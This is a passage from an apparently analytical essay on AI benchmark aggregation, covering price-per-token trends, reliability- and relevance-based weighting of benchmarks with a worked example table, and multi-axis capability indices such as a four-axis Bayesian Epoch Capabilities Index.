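Zhu's study of AI prices shows how much the definition can matter. From January 2025 to July 2026, the log price per token (a short piece of text) fell by 0.07 a year when following the same systems over time, but by 0.51 a year at constant capability. The data did not establish any fall in the price per completed task at constant quality.

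Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to benchmarks they find more reliable or more relevant. These two reasons belong in separate steps. Reliability determines how to combine benchmarks of the same skill, and relevance determines how much each skill counts in the total.

In the running example, suppose A tests general knowledge while B and C both test coding, and sampling error is the only error within each skill. The knowledge estimate is 1.0, and precision weighting of B and C gives a coding estimate of 1.66 with a standard error of 0.13. The analyst then chooses how much coding should count relative to knowledge.

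| Coding's share of the target | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 1.53 | 0.10 |

Precision weighting of all three benchmarks gave 1.02, which is right only for someone who wants coding to count for 4%. The number of questions affects the standard errors in the table but not the shares.

Even when the weights are stated, their effect depends on the units used for each skill. If an analyst doubled the coding scale, the same 50% weight would give differences in coding twice as much influence. Epoch AI scales its mathematics and software indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so a point on each represents a similar amount of typical progress. This convention is reasonable, but it is also a choice. A developer could also pick whichever weights favour its own system, so the weights should be fixed before anyone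 sees the scores.

### Several capabilities and no average

The other reply is to report each capability separately. A hospital choosing a system to read medical images has little use for an average that includes competition mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index even if it is very capable in its field.

Estimating separate capabilities is harder because it requires more data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-scale model predicted held-out scores far better than a one-scale version. But the data also included groups of people, who easily solve some puzzles that are hard for AI systems, so the improvement does not show that four scales are needed to describe AI systems alone.

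Only 6% of the possible scores were available, which left about six per test-taker to estimate four abilities. The fit did not produce one consistent set of scales until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agent scale.

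Separate scores still involve weights, because each scale is a weighted combination of benchmarks. No leading model had been tested on the benchmarks that most clearly define the question-answering scale, so the leading models' positions on that scale come mostly from the assumptions.

An analyst comparing two systems can often avoid choosing weights. If one system is better at every skill, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Otherwise, the analyst can report the weight at which the ranking changes. For instance, X is the better choice if coding makes up more than 40% of the work, and Y is better if it makes up less.
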